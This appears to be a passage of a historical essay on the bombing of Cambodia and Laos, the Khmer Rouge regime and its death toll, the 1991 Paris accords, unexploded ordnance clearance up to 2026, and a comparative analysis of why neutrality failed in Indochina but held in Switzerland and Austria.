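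They therefore compared hamlets that had started out in the same position. Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed that month. The bombed hamlets might already have been harder to take from the Viet Cong, so the researchers matched each one with an unbombed hamlet similar in population, wealth, terrain, distance from the border and the strength of the Viet Cong nearby. After matching, bombing made a Viet Cong hamlet about 13 percentage points more likely to remain one, and a contested hamlet about 9 points more likely to fall under Viet Cong control.

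Kocher and colleagues also estimated the effect by using Viet Cong control in July and August to predict the bombing in September. The estimated effect is in the same direction but too large to believe. In one version, bombing moves a hamlet 9.2 steps towards the Viet Cong on a five-level scale, probably because control in the summer also affected control in December in ways other than through the bombing. The matched comparison is more believable, but it cannot rule out differences between hamlets that nobody recorded. Dell and Querubin's thresholds deal with that problem better, and each study is more convincing because both found an effect in the same direction.

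Evidence from Chechnya suggests that bombardment does not always strengthen insurgents. Jason Lyall found that insurgents attacked less from villages after Russian soldiers, often drunk, had shelled them more or less at random. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen fighters were local and loosely organised, so frightened neighbours could press them to stop. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and outside help, so villagers could not easily oppose them. Kocher and colleagues also point out that attacks may fall because the insurgents have taken full control and no longer need to fight.

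### How far this applies to Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge were a disciplined party with foreign support, which made them more like the Viet Cong than the Chechens. The same air force bombed similar farming villages in Vietnam and Cambodia during the same years, and it was no better at telling guerrillas from civilians in Cambodia. The bombing therefore probably won recruits for the Khmer Rouge, as the witnesses and the CIA reported.

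The bombing's effect on recruitment in Cambodia may have differed in size from its effect in South Vietnam. About four-fifths of the hamlets in Dell and Querubin's comparison were near the two highest thresholds, in places that the South Vietnamese government held fairly securely. People there had some choice about which side to help. In 1973 American aircraft bombed large areas of Cambodia that the Khmer Rouge already ruled, where the party could conscript young men whether they were angry or not. This would make the effect smaller than in South Vietnam. But the raids of 1973 were exceptionally heavy, which might make it larger.

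Both studies measure control of individual hamlets, not the outcome of a war. In the second half of 1969, the bombing reduced support for the South Vietnamese government in individual hamlets, even as the government gained ground in the country as a whole. In Cambodia, the bombing helped the Khmer Rouge recruit, but it also killed their soldiers and kept them out of Phnom Penh in 1973. Without it, they might have won two years earlier, even with fewer men.

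The bombing probably made the Khmer Rouge larger and more popular than they would otherwise have been, but it did not create them, and the evidence does not support Kiernan's description of it as the "most important single factor". That description fits the Vietnamese army better in the early years. Without Vietnamese forces, a few thousand guerrillas would have faced a government army many times their size in 1970, and Lee thinks the government would probably have suppressed them for some time. The Khmer Rouge would still have had Vietnamese protection, Sihanouk's name and a weak opponent if there had been no bombing.

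### The regime and its dead

The Khmer Rouge emptied Phnom Penh as soon as they took it. They forced about two million people, many of them refugees from the countryside, to walk to rural areas without explanation. The motive was probably political, although food was running short in the city. They called the evacuees "new people", in contrast to the "base people" who had lived under their control in the countryside, and put them to hard labour on small rations. By 1976 the whole civilian population was short of food, because the regime fed its troops first and exported food to pay for arms. Clinics had lost their trained staff and medicines. The party killed ethnic Vietnamese, members of the Cham Muslim minority and people connected with the old government, and it later purged its own members.

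No one counted the dead, so demographers work backwards from the size of the population. Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, uses an equation that amounts to this:

excess deaths = population at the start − population at the end + births − deaths expected in normal conditions + arrivals − departures

Because each item on the right is uncertain, Heuveline ran the calculation with many plausible combinations of values, 10,000 according to The Cambodia Daily's *Expert Has New Numbers on Deaths Under KR*. The middle result was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 per cent of the population. There is a 95 per cent chance that the true figure is between 1.2 and 2.8 million. Ewa Tabeau, a demographer working for the tribunal that tried Khmer Rouge leaders, reviewed twelve sources in 2009 and settled on 1.75 to 2.2 million.

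Earlier estimates of the death toll range from 741,000 to 3.3 million. The highest came from the government that replaced the Khmer Rouge, which added up reported deaths without checking for duplicates. According to Heuveline's 2001 study, most analysts think executions account for a third to a half of the total, or 500,000 to a million people. Hunger, exhaustion and disease killed the rest.

Outside governments did little to stop this. In November 1975 Kissinger told Thailand's foreign minister to let the Cambodians know that America would be friends with them, although he called them "murderous thugs". Vietnam eventually removed the regime, but for its own reasons. The Khmer Rouge had been raiding Vietnamese territory, and fighting between the two countries worsened in 1977. Vietnamese troops entered Cambodia that December and withdrew after a few weeks. They returned at the end of 1978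 and reached Phnom Penh in January 1979, after the Khmer Rouge leaders had fled towards the mountains of the north and northwest. Many people then left the fields to go home or look for their families, and the neglected crops and a drought led to a famine that year.

### Who was responsible for what

The Khmer Rouge leaders were responsible for the killing. They decided to empty the cities, export food from a hungry country and execute people by category after the war had ended, at least twenty months after the last American bomb fell. Laos also counts against the idea that bombing turned a communist movement into a genocidal one. The United States dropped about four times as much bomb tonnage on Laos as on Cambodia, and the Pathet Lao persecuted many people after their victory but killed far fewer than the Khmer Rouge did.

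Some deaths in 1975 are harder to assign. The war had ruined the harvest and left Phnom Penh dependent on American food, so people would have gone hungry that year under any government. Heuveline notes that analysts are unlikely to agree on how to divide such deaths between the two regimes. But the Khmer Rouge made the shortage far deadlier by driving the sick and the old onto the roads, and the shortage left by the war cannot explain four years of starvation.

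Responsibility for bringing the Khmer Rouge to power is more widely shared. Hanoi fought their early battles, Sihanouk recruited for them and China supported them, all for reasons that had little to do with what Pol Pot intended for Cambodia. Lon Nol started a war he could not win. The United States encouraged him to keep fighting and bombed the countryside on his behalf, even after the CIA reported that the Khmer Rouge were using the bombing to recruit. None of these governments planned the killing that followed, and in 1970 hardly anyone outside the party knew enough about Pol Pot to predict it.

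The United States was also directly responsible for the people its bombs killed, whatever effect the bombing had on the Khmer Rouge. In December 1970 Nixon demanded much heavier attacks inside Cambodia. Kissinger passed the order to his deputy, Alexander Haig, as "anything that flies, on anything that moves".

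## Unexploded bombs, lasting damage and a second neutrality agreement, 1979–2026

### Cambodia as a battlefield in the 1980s

The Vietnamese army that drove out the Khmer Rouge in January 1979 stayed for ten years. Hanoi set up a new government in Phnom Penh and protected it with about 150,000 troops. Hun Sen, a former Khmer Rouge officer who had defected to Vietnam, became its prime minister in 1985. Vietnam took charge of defence, internal security and foreign affairs, according to Keller's *UNTAC in Cambodia* (2005). The government controlled more than 80 per cent of the territory but had almost no recognition outside the Soviet bloc.

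China saw Vietnam as a Soviet ally on its southern border. It sent its army into northern Vietnam for a month in early 1979, then rearmed the Khmer Rouge, who had fled to the Thai frontier. Stam (2023), in *The imperative of success*, puts their rebuilt army at about 30,000 and says Thailand passed on the Chinese weapons. Sihanouk and Son Sann, his negotiator in 1968, each led a smaller non-communist force and asked Washington for arms. Washington referred them to Beijing, which would help only if they allied with the Khmer Rouge. Sihanouk made it a condition that a UN force disarm every faction once the Vietnamese had left. The Khmer Rouge refused, but he joined them anyway in June 1982. The French name of his movement called for an "independent, neutral, peaceful and cooperative" Cambodia.

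In 1985 the Vietnamese destroyed the resistance bases inside Cambodia, but the fighters retreated into Thailand, much as Vietnamese communists had once retreated into Cambodia. According to Stam, the occupation cost Hanoi a billion dollars a year and killed 55,000 Vietnamese in total.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted better relations with China, whose main condition was an end to Soviet support for the occupation. Vietnam, which was also short of money and trade, withdrew its last troops in September 1989. The civil war continued because the factions still received foreign arms.

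A peace conference in Paris had failed that summer. Hun Sen and Hanoi had proposed that his government run the elections, supervised by a small commission like the one of 1954, while the resistance wanted the UN to run them. The five permanent members of the Security Council then wrote a settlement. China and the United States would not normalize relations with Vietnam unless it accepted the settlement, and Vietnam pressed Hun Sen to make concessions. The factions signed the settlement in Paris on 23 October 1991.

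### The terms of 1991 and 1962

Cambodia and eighteen other states signed two main agreements, one on ending the war and one on Cambodia's sovereignty and neutrality. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on a Comprehensive Political Settlement of the Cambodia Conflict* (1991) contains both texts. Together, the agreements amounted to a neutralization like that of Laos in 1962, but with much stronger supervision.

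| | Laos, 1962 | Cambodia, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| The neutral's promises | No alliances, foreign bases or SEATO protection | "Perpetual neutrality" in the constitution; no foreign bases or incompatible alliances |
| Other states' promises | To respect Lao neutrality | To "recognize and to respect" Cambodian neutrality |
| Supervision | The ICC, which had inspectors but no troops | A UN mission with soldiers and civilian administrators |
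| Foreign forces | To leave through checkpoints within a fixed period | To leave at once, with UN soldiers escorting any that remained |
| Outside arms | Banned, except those the government considered necessary for defence | Banned for every faction during the transition |
| Local armies | Each faction kept its own | At least 70 per cent to demobilise, the rest to hand their weapons to the UN |
| After a violation | Consultation | Immediate consultation, with possible referral to the Security Council |

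The United Nations Transitional Authority in Cambodia (UNTAC) could investigate violations on its own initiative, whereas in Laos a faction could use its cabinet veto to obstruct an inspection. The four Cambodian factions sat on a Supreme National Council, which could advise UNTAC. If they disagreed, Sihanouk decided what advice to give, and if he could not, the decision passed to the UN's special representative. The representative also judged whether any advice was consistent with the agreement, so no faction had a veto.

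UNTAC also took control of the ministries that could most easily influence an election: foreign affairs, defence, finance, public security and information. It could place its own staff in them and remove officials. Laos, Thailand and Vietnam promised to prevent military aid for the factions from crossing their territory and to accept UN liaison officers who would help investigate complaints.

The agreement's signatories promised to respect Cambodia's neutrality but not to defend it. Cambodia therefore still had no guarantor, even though one part of the agreement is headed "International Guarantees". The Security Council could order stronger measures, but any permanent member could veto them.

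### Whether the agreement brought peace

Vietnam's army left two years before the agreement was signed. After the ceremony, Igor Rogachev, a senior Soviet diplomat, said that the main objective, an end to foreign support for the war, had been achieved before the first peacekeeper arrived. Stam argues that the great powers fuelled the war and then imposed a peace that suited them, and that Hun Sen, Sihanouk and Son Sann could have made peace much earlier without the Khmer Rouge if China and the United States had allowed it. The three reached several partial agreements, which the United States opposed. But a deal without the Khmer Rouge, the strongest of the resistance forces, would have stopped the fighting only if China had also stopped arming them.

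UNTAC could not enforce the agreement on the Khmer Rouge, who refused to disarm and boycotted the election of May 1993. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Peace and Monarchy Return*, they renounced the agreement and went back to war. After the election, Hun Sen shared the office of prime minister with Sihanouk's son Ranariddh, and Sihanouk became king again. VOA Khmer describes the accords as "never fully implemented".

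Even so, the renewed fighting did not draw foreign armies back in. China had stopped supporting the Khmer Rouge, and the movement collapsed by 1999. In Laos, by contrast, North Vietnam and the United States both broke the 1962 agreement because North Vietnam still needed the Trail and the United States still wanted to close it. The end of the rivalry between China, Vietnam and the Soviet Union therefore probably did more for peace than the wording of the 1991 accords. The accords did help by giving China a way to abandon the Khmer Rouge without admitting defeat. The UN mission also ran an election, and The Cambodia Daily's *Dancing to Different Tunes* estimates that the accords brought perhaps $2 billion into a very poor economy.

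The signatories, including Thailand, had also promised to settle disputes with Cambodia peacefully. In July 2025, Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days over their border.

### Unexploded bombs in Laos

American aircraft dropped about 270 million cluster submunitions on Laos between 1964 and 1973. These are bombs about the size of a tennis ball that a larger casing scatters over a wide area. Lao people call them "bombies". Roughly 30 per cent failed to explode, leaving about 80 million in the ground, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026). Both figures are estimates, since nobody can count the submunitions still buried.

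Clearance teams had destroyed about 2.1 million items of unexploded ordnance (UXO) by September 2026, including 1,286,042 submunitions and 5,239 large bombs. Xinhua's *Laos intensifies efforts to address UXO threat* (2026) puts the area cleared at 105,909 hectares, four-fifths of it farmland. The submunitions destroyed make up less than 2 per cent of the estimated total. Teams destroyed 59,651 items of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, and at that pace clearing the rest would take about a thousand years. Laos does not need to find every one, because the teams can prioritise land that people farm or build on.

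Survey and clearance work in those ten months covered 5,202 hectares, 69 per cent of the year's target. According to Xinhua's *Laos reaffirms commitment to addressing UXO as key development priority* (2026), 13 accidents in the same period injured 23 people and killed one. Children were the most vulnerable group. The government aims to keep casualties below 38 a year and was on course to do so, with 24 by the end of October.

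Casualty figures leave out people who avoid good land, or who work it despite the risk of bombs. In *Cluster Bombs Still Threaten Lao Farmers Decades After War*, Mechanic (2026) describes a tractor driver in Khammouane province who knows any field he ploughs may have a bomb under it, but has no other job. Mechanic directs the Lao programme of the Mines Advisory Group, a clearance charity.

From 14 to 18 September 2026, Laos hosted the third Review Conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans these weapons. Prime Minister Sonexay Siphandone asked the other members to speed up clearance and do more for victims. Delegates visited Phikyai, a village near Luang Prabang where surveyors had confirmed 347 hectares as hazardous. Since 2016, teams had cleared 120 of those hectares and found 3,461 explosive items, or about 29 per hectare.

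### Mines and bombs in Cambodia

Several wars left landmines and unexploded bombs and shells in Cambodia. Those in the east and northeast are mainly American bombs and shells. Most of the landmines are in the west. The Khmer Rouge, the Vietnamese, the Thai army and Cambodian government forces laid them, many along the Thai border during the fighting of the 1980s.

According to figures in *The aerial bombing of Cambodia and the recovery of communities* (Lenhart, Norris and Ta, 2025), mines and UXO caused more than 64,700 casualties in Cambodia between 1979 and 2019, including over 19,700 deaths. Annual casualties fell from several thousand in the mid-1990s to fewer than a hundred in the early 2020s. These totals cannot be compared directly with the Lao ones to measure the effects of American bombing, because so many of the Cambodian casualties stepped on mines.

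### Who pays

No treaty obliges the United States to pay for clearing its bombs. In the 1973 Paris agreement, it said it would contribute to reconstruction in North Vietnam and "throughout Indochina". *The Third Indochina War* (2024) recounts that Hanoi asked for this money after 1975, but the Ford and Carter administrations would not discuss it until Vietnam accounted for missing American servicemen. The 1991 agreements called for international help to rebuild Cambodia but did not require the states that had fought there to pay a share. The Convention on Cluster Munitions promotes aid to affected countries, but the United States has not joined it.

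Bomb and mine clearance in Laos and Cambodia depends heavily on donations from foreign governments. The United States has been one of the largest donors, and in 2016 President Barack Obama promised Laos $90 million over three years. In January 2025 the United States suspended most of its foreign aid, including money for demining, and some Cambodian teams had to stop work until it granted an exemption weeks later. Clearance teams need to plan for decades of work with funding that donors can withdraw at any time.

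### Long-term effects on villages in Laos

Economists have tried to measure how the bombing affected the places it hit. As in South Vietnam, a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed villages would be misleading, here because many targets were in remote areas that were already poor.

Yamada and Yamada (2021), in *The long-term causal effect of U.S. bombing missions on economic development*, studied about 10,000 Lao villages. They used each southern village's distance to the Ho Chi Minh Trail to predict how heavily it was bombed. For northern villages, they used the distance to the most heavily bombed village in Xieng Khouang, the province that contains the Plain of Jars. They then compared predicted bombing with each village's brightness in night-time satellite images, a rough measure of economic activity, controlling for altitude, slope, weather, district and pre-war population.

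Their estimates imply approximately these changes in brightness for a village with 10 per cent more bombing:

| Year | Northern Laos | Southern Laos |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | −1% | no clear effect |
| 2005 | −2% | no clear effect |
| 2013 | −4% | +6%, but statistically weak |

Researchers found no clear effect of bombing on population density in the north, so people seem to have returned to bombed areas without becoming as prosperous as people elsewhere.

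Yamada and Yamada suggest that the south did better because the Trail became a road network that brought trade and investment. This is plausible, but it undermines their method, which assumes that distance from the Trail affects a village only through bombing. If villages near the Trail also gained from its roads, the estimate for the south combines the harm from bombs with the benefit of roads. The northern result has a similar weakness because the villages nearest the centre of the bombing are also unusually high and mountainous, though the controls for altitude and slope should reduce this problem. The harm in the north is still the more convincing result, because it persisted when Yamada and Yamada excluded the most distant villages and, separately, the most heavily bombed ones.

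### Schooling and health in Cambodia

Saing and Kazianga (2017), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Violent Conflicts on Human Capital*, compared the schooling of Cambodians who were 7 to 12 years old in 1969, when the heavy bombing began, with that of people who were already past primary school. They tested whether the gap between the two groups was wider in heavily bombed districts.

One standard deviation more bombing, a typical difference between districts, reduced the younger group's schooling slightly, by 0.11 to 0.23 years, or roughly one to three months. Women in that group had 0.2 more children on average and married about four months earlier. Saing and Kazianga found no effect on earnings or on women's height, which they used as a measure of health. They warn that the weakest children may have died, which would make the survivors look healthier.

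There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. First, much of the ground fighting took place in the heavily bombed districts, and it closed schools too. Second, the study measures bombing by weight, using the same data that produced the 2.7-million-ton total Owen and Kiernan withdrew. If every weight were ten times too high, the results would not change, because they depend on differences between districts. But if only some of the records were wrong, the study would have ranked some districts as more heavily bombed than they were.

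Lenhart and colleagues rely mainly on where the bombs fell, so this error affects their results less. Bombs often fail to explode in soft, fertile soil, and bombed areas with soft soil have more UXO accidents today, by an amount equal to 18 per cent of the average rate. The researchers therefore compared women living just inside bombed areas with women living just outside them, separately for hard and soft ground.

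On hard ground, women in the bombed areas were 2.5 percentage points less likely than their neighbours to be underweight and 3 points less likely to be anaemic. Their families also had higher incomes and lived closer to clinics. On soft ground, bombing either had no effect on health or harmed it slightly. Farms there had lower yields, and families were more likely to run short of food.

Lenhart and colleagues attribute the better results on hard ground to postwar rebuilding, which was safe where the bombs had exploded. Migration could explain part of the difference, if healthier and richer families moved to the rebuilt places. Either way, the finding does not mean that bombing benefited the people it hit, many of whom had died or fled.

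The two Cambodian studies are more compatible than they first appear. Saing and Kazianga measured a loss to people who were children during the war, which later rebuilding could not undo. Lenhart and colleagues measured conditions more than thirty years later, and many of the women in their sample were too young to have been at school during the bombing. Saing and Kazianga also combined areas of hard and soft ground, so gains in one and losses in the other could have cancelled out in their health results.

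Unexploded bombs may also explain part of the lasting harm in northern Laos, but Yamada and Yamada did not measure contamination directly. Lenhart and colleagues cite two other studies that found lasting damage in Laos, one to education and one to the economy. The second study traced the damage to unexploded ordnance. If that is right, the economic case for clearance is strongest on soft farmland, where the soil is most valuable and the bombs were least likely to explode.

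## Why neutrality failed there and held elsewhere

Weak states have often stayed out of wars between stronger neighbours, so weakness alone does not explain what happened to Laos and Cambodia. American scholars studied the problem during the war. In 1966 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published *Neutralization in Southeast Asia*, a study by the Princeton professors Cyril Black, Klaus Knorr, Oran Young and Richard Falk (who later criticized the invasion of Cambodia). In 1968 the four published a book on neutralization in general, which has a chapter titled "Areas Suitable for Neutralization" and reprints the 1962 agreement on Laos in an appendix.

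According to NZPA-Reuter's *Neutralisation Favoured*, the professors in the Senate study thought neutralization deserved serious consideration only if the alternative was a large American army in South Vietnam for twenty years or more. They admitted it might not stop covert aggression. They expected it to work less well than in Europe, because the Asian states were less developed and civil strife would continue. But they hoped this strife would draw in other countries less often. They thought the best time to negotiate was when every party looked strong and none expected to win soon. Those conditions fit Cambodia in 1991 better than Laos in 1961, when the communists were winning.

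### Five explanations

Most explanations of why neutrality holds or fails are based on five factors: the territory's military value, whether every belligerent accepts the neutrality, the country's internal unity, its ability to defend itself, and whether a guarantor will act.

Military value did the most to undermine neutrality in Indochina, because North Vietnam could not easily supply its war in the South without crossing Laos and Cambodia. A state that nobody needs to cross can easily stay neutral. Mongolia announced in 2015 that it wished to be regarded as neutral, with no treaty to support the claim. *What a ‘Neutralization’ of Ukraine Actually Means* (Modern Diplomacy, 2022) points out that the missing treaty does not matter, because no one disputes Mongolia's status. Cambodia had also declared its own neutrality, but it bordered the war in South Vietnam.

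The 1962 agreement on Laos wrongly assumed that the great powers could guarantee their allies' compliance, as *'A Good, Bad Deal'* (Wehrle, 1998) shows from Harriman's papers. The Soviet negotiator, Pushkin, promised to take responsibility for North Vietnamese and Chinese compliance, though Harriman could not see what Moscow would gain by it. William Sullivan, then Harriman's assistant, later said that the Americans had begun the talks believing that Moscow dictated policy to Beijing and Hanoi, and learned otherwise only towards the end. After the communist attack on Nam Tha in May 1962, the American ambassador in Moscow warned that the Soviet Union had less influence over the Pathet Lao than Washington had over Phoumi, because China could replace any Soviet aid.

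Washington did not control its own side either. In September 1961 Phoumi confirmed that three companies of Chinese Nationalist troops were in northern Laos, after Washington had publicly denied it. South Vietnam's President Diem wanted to partition Laos because he expected a neutral government to be too weak to close the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Both Vietnamese governments signed the agreement in 1962, but they were still fighting each other over the South, and neither could risk leaving the Trail to the other.

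Laos's internal divisions gave outsiders an opportunity to intervene. Each Lao faction had foreign suppliers, who could describe their involvement as help for a Lao ally. The law of neutrality is also less useful in such a conflict because it does not apply to civil wars, as the Swiss foreign ministry explains in *Neutrality* (FDFA, 2026).

Austria, which became neutral in 1955, had no such division. Its communists hoped for at least a quarter of the vote in November 1945 but got 5.42 per cent (Crawford 2003, *Three Attempts at Cold War Neutralization*). In 1950 they supported strikes by up to 120,000 workers, most of whom soon went back to work. The Soviet Union had troops in Austria but no large local party to put in power, and no Austrian faction had an army for it to supply.

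A small country's defences matter even if it could not win a war. Karsh, who writes on neutrality, argues that belligerents must expect to gain from leaving a neutral alone, but that this may not be enough. They may violate its neutrality for a negligible benefit if they expect almost no losses, so the neutral must also threaten them with disproportionate losses. Laos could not make that threat. Unger, the American ambassador, recalled in a passage quoted by Benson that Souvanna Phouma tried in various ways to block traffic on the Trail, but only in ways that would not pull Laos into the Vietnam War. This makes Souvanna look less passive than his public silence did, but his efforts still did Hanoi very little harm.

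A guarantor can punish an invader when the neutral state is too weak to do so. Britain acted on its 1839 guarantee of Belgium when Germany invaded in 1914. But guarantors can also violate the neutrality themselves. In 1815 Austria, Russia and Prussia declared the city of Cracow "for ever" neutral under their protection, and in 1846 Austria annexed it with the agreement of the other two.

Promises weaker than a guarantee have a poor record. In 1994 Ukraine received security "assurances" under which the signatories were to bring any aggression before the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Ukraine passed a law on non-alignment in 2010, and Russia invaded in 2014. The United States Institute of Peace judges that Ukraine's neutrality made the invasion easier. That is hard to prove, since Russia invaded on a far larger scale in 2022, after Ukraine had dropped the policy and was seeking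 to join NATO.

### Six cases compared

The table applies the five explanations to Laos, Cambodia and four other countries. It includes Thailand, which was not neutral, to show what happened to a neighbour that chose an alliance.

| Case | Military value | Did all belligerents accept its neutrality? | Internal unity | Own defences | Guarantor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laos, 1962–75 | High: supply route | No | Low: rival armies | Very weak | None | Foreign armies, heavy bombing, communist takeover |
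| Cambodia, 1954–70 | High: sanctuaries and a port | Only while each side tolerated the other's violations | Fair until the revolts of 1967–68 | Weak | None | Mostly peace, then war |
| Belgium, 1914 | High: route into France | No | Good | Moderate | Britain, which fought | Invasion and four years of occupation |
| Switzerland, 1939–45 | Moderate: Alpine railways | Yes, in practice | High | Strong | None acted | No invasion |
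| Austria, 1955–91 | Moderate, with no war on its territory to raise it | Yes: all four former occupiers | High | Weak | None | Peace |
| Thailand, 1964–75 | High for American air bases, low as a route to South Vietnam | Not neutral | Fair, with a rebellion in border areas | Moderate | An ally, the United States | No bombing, some ground raids |

Belgium had most of what Laos lacked, including a guarantor, Britain, that kept its word. Germany invaded anyway because its war plan depended on going through Belgium to get around the French fortresses. British intervention helped defeat Germany, but only after most of Belgium had spent four years under occupation.

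France and Prussia had fought in 1870 without entering Belgium. In *Innocent Blood*, Bollt attributes the difference from 1914 to how individual leaders of large states understood their situation, a factor he adds to eight from earlier scholarship. Leaders surely mattered, but circumstances had changed too. In 1870 Britain signed treaties with France and Prussia promising to fight whichever violated Belgian neutrality. France also had not yet built the fortresses that made the Belgian route so valuable in 1914.

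Switzerland mobilised more than 400,000 men in 1939, from a population of about four million. From 1940 its army prepared to retreat into the Alps and destroy the railway tunnels between Germany and Italy. Germany drew up plans to invade but never used them, partly because of this deterrent. Germany was also buying Swiss manufactured goods, selling gold to Swiss banks and sending freight to Italy through the tunnels, and an invasion would have put all of this at risk. It therefore had both reasons for restraint that Karsh describes.

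Sweden also stayed out of the Second World War, but it let German soldiers travel on its railways to and from occupied Norway until 1943. Like Sihanouk's arms traffic, this was hard to reconcile with the Hague rules. Sweden escaped retaliation largely because Britain had little to gain by attacking it. The United States, by contrast, had aircraft close to Cambodia and was already fighting the troops that Sihanouk's shipments supplied.

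Austria's neutrality held although the country had a weak army and no guarantor. Its neutrality was also easier to maintain than Laos's, because the blocs never fought each other in Europe. Crawford points out that either side could push much further in Laos than in Austria, where fighting might have started a third world war. He counts both countries as successes, writing that they stayed outside the American and Soviet spheres for the rest of the Cold War. He is wrong about Laos, but right that in both negotiations the superpower with less local support accepted neutrality after failing to win the country over. Since similar bargaining led to such different results, conditions after the signing probably explain more than the diplomacy does.

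Thailand's experience might suggest that Laos and Cambodia should have chosen an ally. American aircraft flew much of their bombing of North Vietnam and Laos from Thai bases, yet North Vietnam never bombed Thailand. According to Wehrle, an American admiral apparently promised the Thai ruler, Sarit Thanarat, some form of protection in return for helping to put pressure on Phoumi. Kennedy then sent 5,000 troops to the Thai border with Laos in May 1962.

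North Vietnam had hardly any bombers, and it did not need Thai territory to reach South Vietnam. Thailand did not escape the war entirely. Communist guerrillas fought in its border provinces for years, and commandos raided several of the air bases there. South Vietnam had much closer American protection than Thailand and suffered far more. Thailand may have benefited from its alliance with the United States, but it probably benefited more from its location.

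### What so few cases can show

Six cases are too few to show how much each explanation matters. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table contains only a few of them. Laos did badly on all five, so its failure cannot show which one was decisive. The judgments in the table also rely partly on hindsight, since a territory's value is easier to recognize after an army has crossed it.

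The answer also depends on the choice of cases. Switzerland makes armed neutrality look reliable, but in 1940 Germany invaded neutral Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. The National Interest's *Securing Strategic Buffer Space* uses a different set of cases, four conflicts from Byzantine times to the First World War, and emphasises the balance of power between the rivals. If one rival is much stronger, it refuses to compromise, and the weaker one may try to seize the buffer territory first.

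Belgium shows that a treaty, a united country and a willing guarantor are not always enough to preserve neutrality, and Austria shows that neutrality can last without a guarantor. Comparing Belgium in 1870 and 1914 is more informative than most comparisons because the country and its treaty were the same both times. It suggests that neutrality depends heavily on how much a belligerent needs the territory in a particular war, and on whether anyone has credibly threatened in advance to respond to a violation.

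### An illustration with numbers

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how two governments can both violate a country's neutrality even if neither wants to harm it. Suppose North Vietnam gains 10 from using a route through the neutral country, and the United States loses whatever North Vietnam gains. Bombing the route reduces that gain by 4, but the United States loses 1 by bombing. Whoever violates the neutrality first incurs a penalty, *p*. The neutral country loses 50 if one side uses the route and the other bombs it and, for simplicity, nothing otherwise.

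| What happens | North Vietnam | United States | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side violates the neutrality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North Vietnam uses the route, and the United States does not bomb | 10 − *p* | −10 | 0 |
| North Vietnam uses the route, and the United States bombs it | 6 − *p* | −7 | −50 |

Once North Vietnam is using the route, the United States loses 10 if it does nothing and 7 if it bombs, so it bombs. It incurs no penalty because it was not the first violator. North Vietnam can foresee this and expects a net gain of 6 − *p* if it uses the route and 0 if it does not, so it uses the route whenever *p* is below 6. If *p* is 2, North Vietnam gains 4, the United States loses 7 and the neutral country loses 50.

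Both governments would make the same decision even if the neutral's loss were 500. *Titans that clash and a state that buffers* (2023) analyses a more general game with a similar starting point, in which the middle state is passive and only its two neighbours can declare war. In that game too, the middle state's survival depends on what its neighbours stand to gain.

Several changes to the model would alter the result. Suppose *p* stays at 2 except where stated:

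- **A larger penalty.** If *p* is above 6, North Vietnam does not use the route and the United States has nothing to bomb.
- **A less valuable route.** North Vietnam stays out if the route is worth less than 6. Peace in South Vietnam would have made it worth almost nothing.
- **A neutral that can fight.** North Vietnam stays out if the neutral's army can make it pay more than 4 to get through.
- **More effective bombing.** North Vietnam stays out if it expects bombing to remove more than 8 of the 10. The real bombing never stopped enough supplies to have this effect.
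- **Restraint on one side only.** If bombing costs the United States more than 4, it does not bomb. North Vietnam then keeps 8 and continues to use the route.

The last change spares the neutral from bombs but does not restore its neutrality. Cambodia was roughly in this position until 1969, while Johnson refused to bomb the sanctuaries. The United States would also stop bombing if it gave the neutral's losses more than 6 per cent of the weight it gave its own, because bombing improves the American position by 3 and the neutral loses 50.

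Reducing the route's value would have required settling the war in Vietnam. In 1961 Chester Bowles, then a senior State Department official, proposed a belt of independent countries made up of Laos, Cambodia, South Vietnam, Thailand, Burma and Malaya. According to Wehrle, Harriman may have raised the idea of neutralizing Vietnam with Hanoi's foreign minister the day before the Laos agreement was signed, but North Vietnam insisted that American support personnel leave South Vietnam first. A week later Harriman told the secretary of state that Bowles's plan was impractical and that the communists could not be trusted.

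### Who could have imposed the penalty

A penalty deters only if the violator expects it to be imposed. In the model, a penalty of 12 with a one-in-ten chance of being imposed counts as 1.2. That chance would have to be above one half to keep North Vietnam off the route. In Laos, the ICC's unanimity rule made an official finding against Hanoi very unlikely, and even after such a finding the treaty required only consultation.

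The Soviet Union and China could have punished Hanoi by withholding aid, but only if both did so, and they were competing for its friendship. India was impartial enough to judge violations, but it lacked the power to punish them and had never promised to.

The United States was strong enough to punish North Vietnam for violating Laotian neutrality, but it was also a party to the war. From 1965 it was bombing North Vietnam because of the fighting in the South. Hanoi could not expect to avoid the bombing merely by leaving Laos, so the threat of bombing did not deter it from staying. Britain was in a better position in 1870 because it could punish either side and was not already at war with either.

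Congress eventually placed limits on the American side, but North Vietnam had no independent legislature or press to restrain its government.

### The best choice available

The case for neutrality in Laos rests mainly on how bad the alternatives were in 1961. An alliance with the United States had already produced a weak army and a civil war. Wehrle reports that early that year the British foreign secretary saw little hope of halting the Pathet Lao without tactical nuclear weapons. American planners considered dividing the country between a communist north and a rightist south, but Harriman told Kennedy that American troops would have to defend the south. Kennedy refused to send troops into Laos, even when Harriman recommended it.

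Harriman defended the result in July 1964, writing that "we have lost practically no territory" and that neutralization had kept the Mekong valley out of communist hands. His claim about territory was overstated, since Kong Le had just lost the Plain of Jars. Critics such as Norman Hannah argue that the settlement let North Vietnam send more men and supplies down the Trail. Wehrle accepts that the traffic increased but replies that a Pathet Lao victory would have allowed even more. This is a good argument against letting Laos fall, but a weaker one against partition. Partition might have blocked part of the Trail, though probably only by turning southern Laos into a front line for American soldiers.

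Wehrle measures success largely by American interests. The Lao benefited less, though neutrality probably helped to keep American divisions out between 1965 and 1968, and most of the Mekong towns escaped heavy fighting. The people of the Plain of Jars had no comparable protection. They might have been no safer in a communist Laos, because Hanoi would still have used the Trail and Washington would still have wanted to bomb it.

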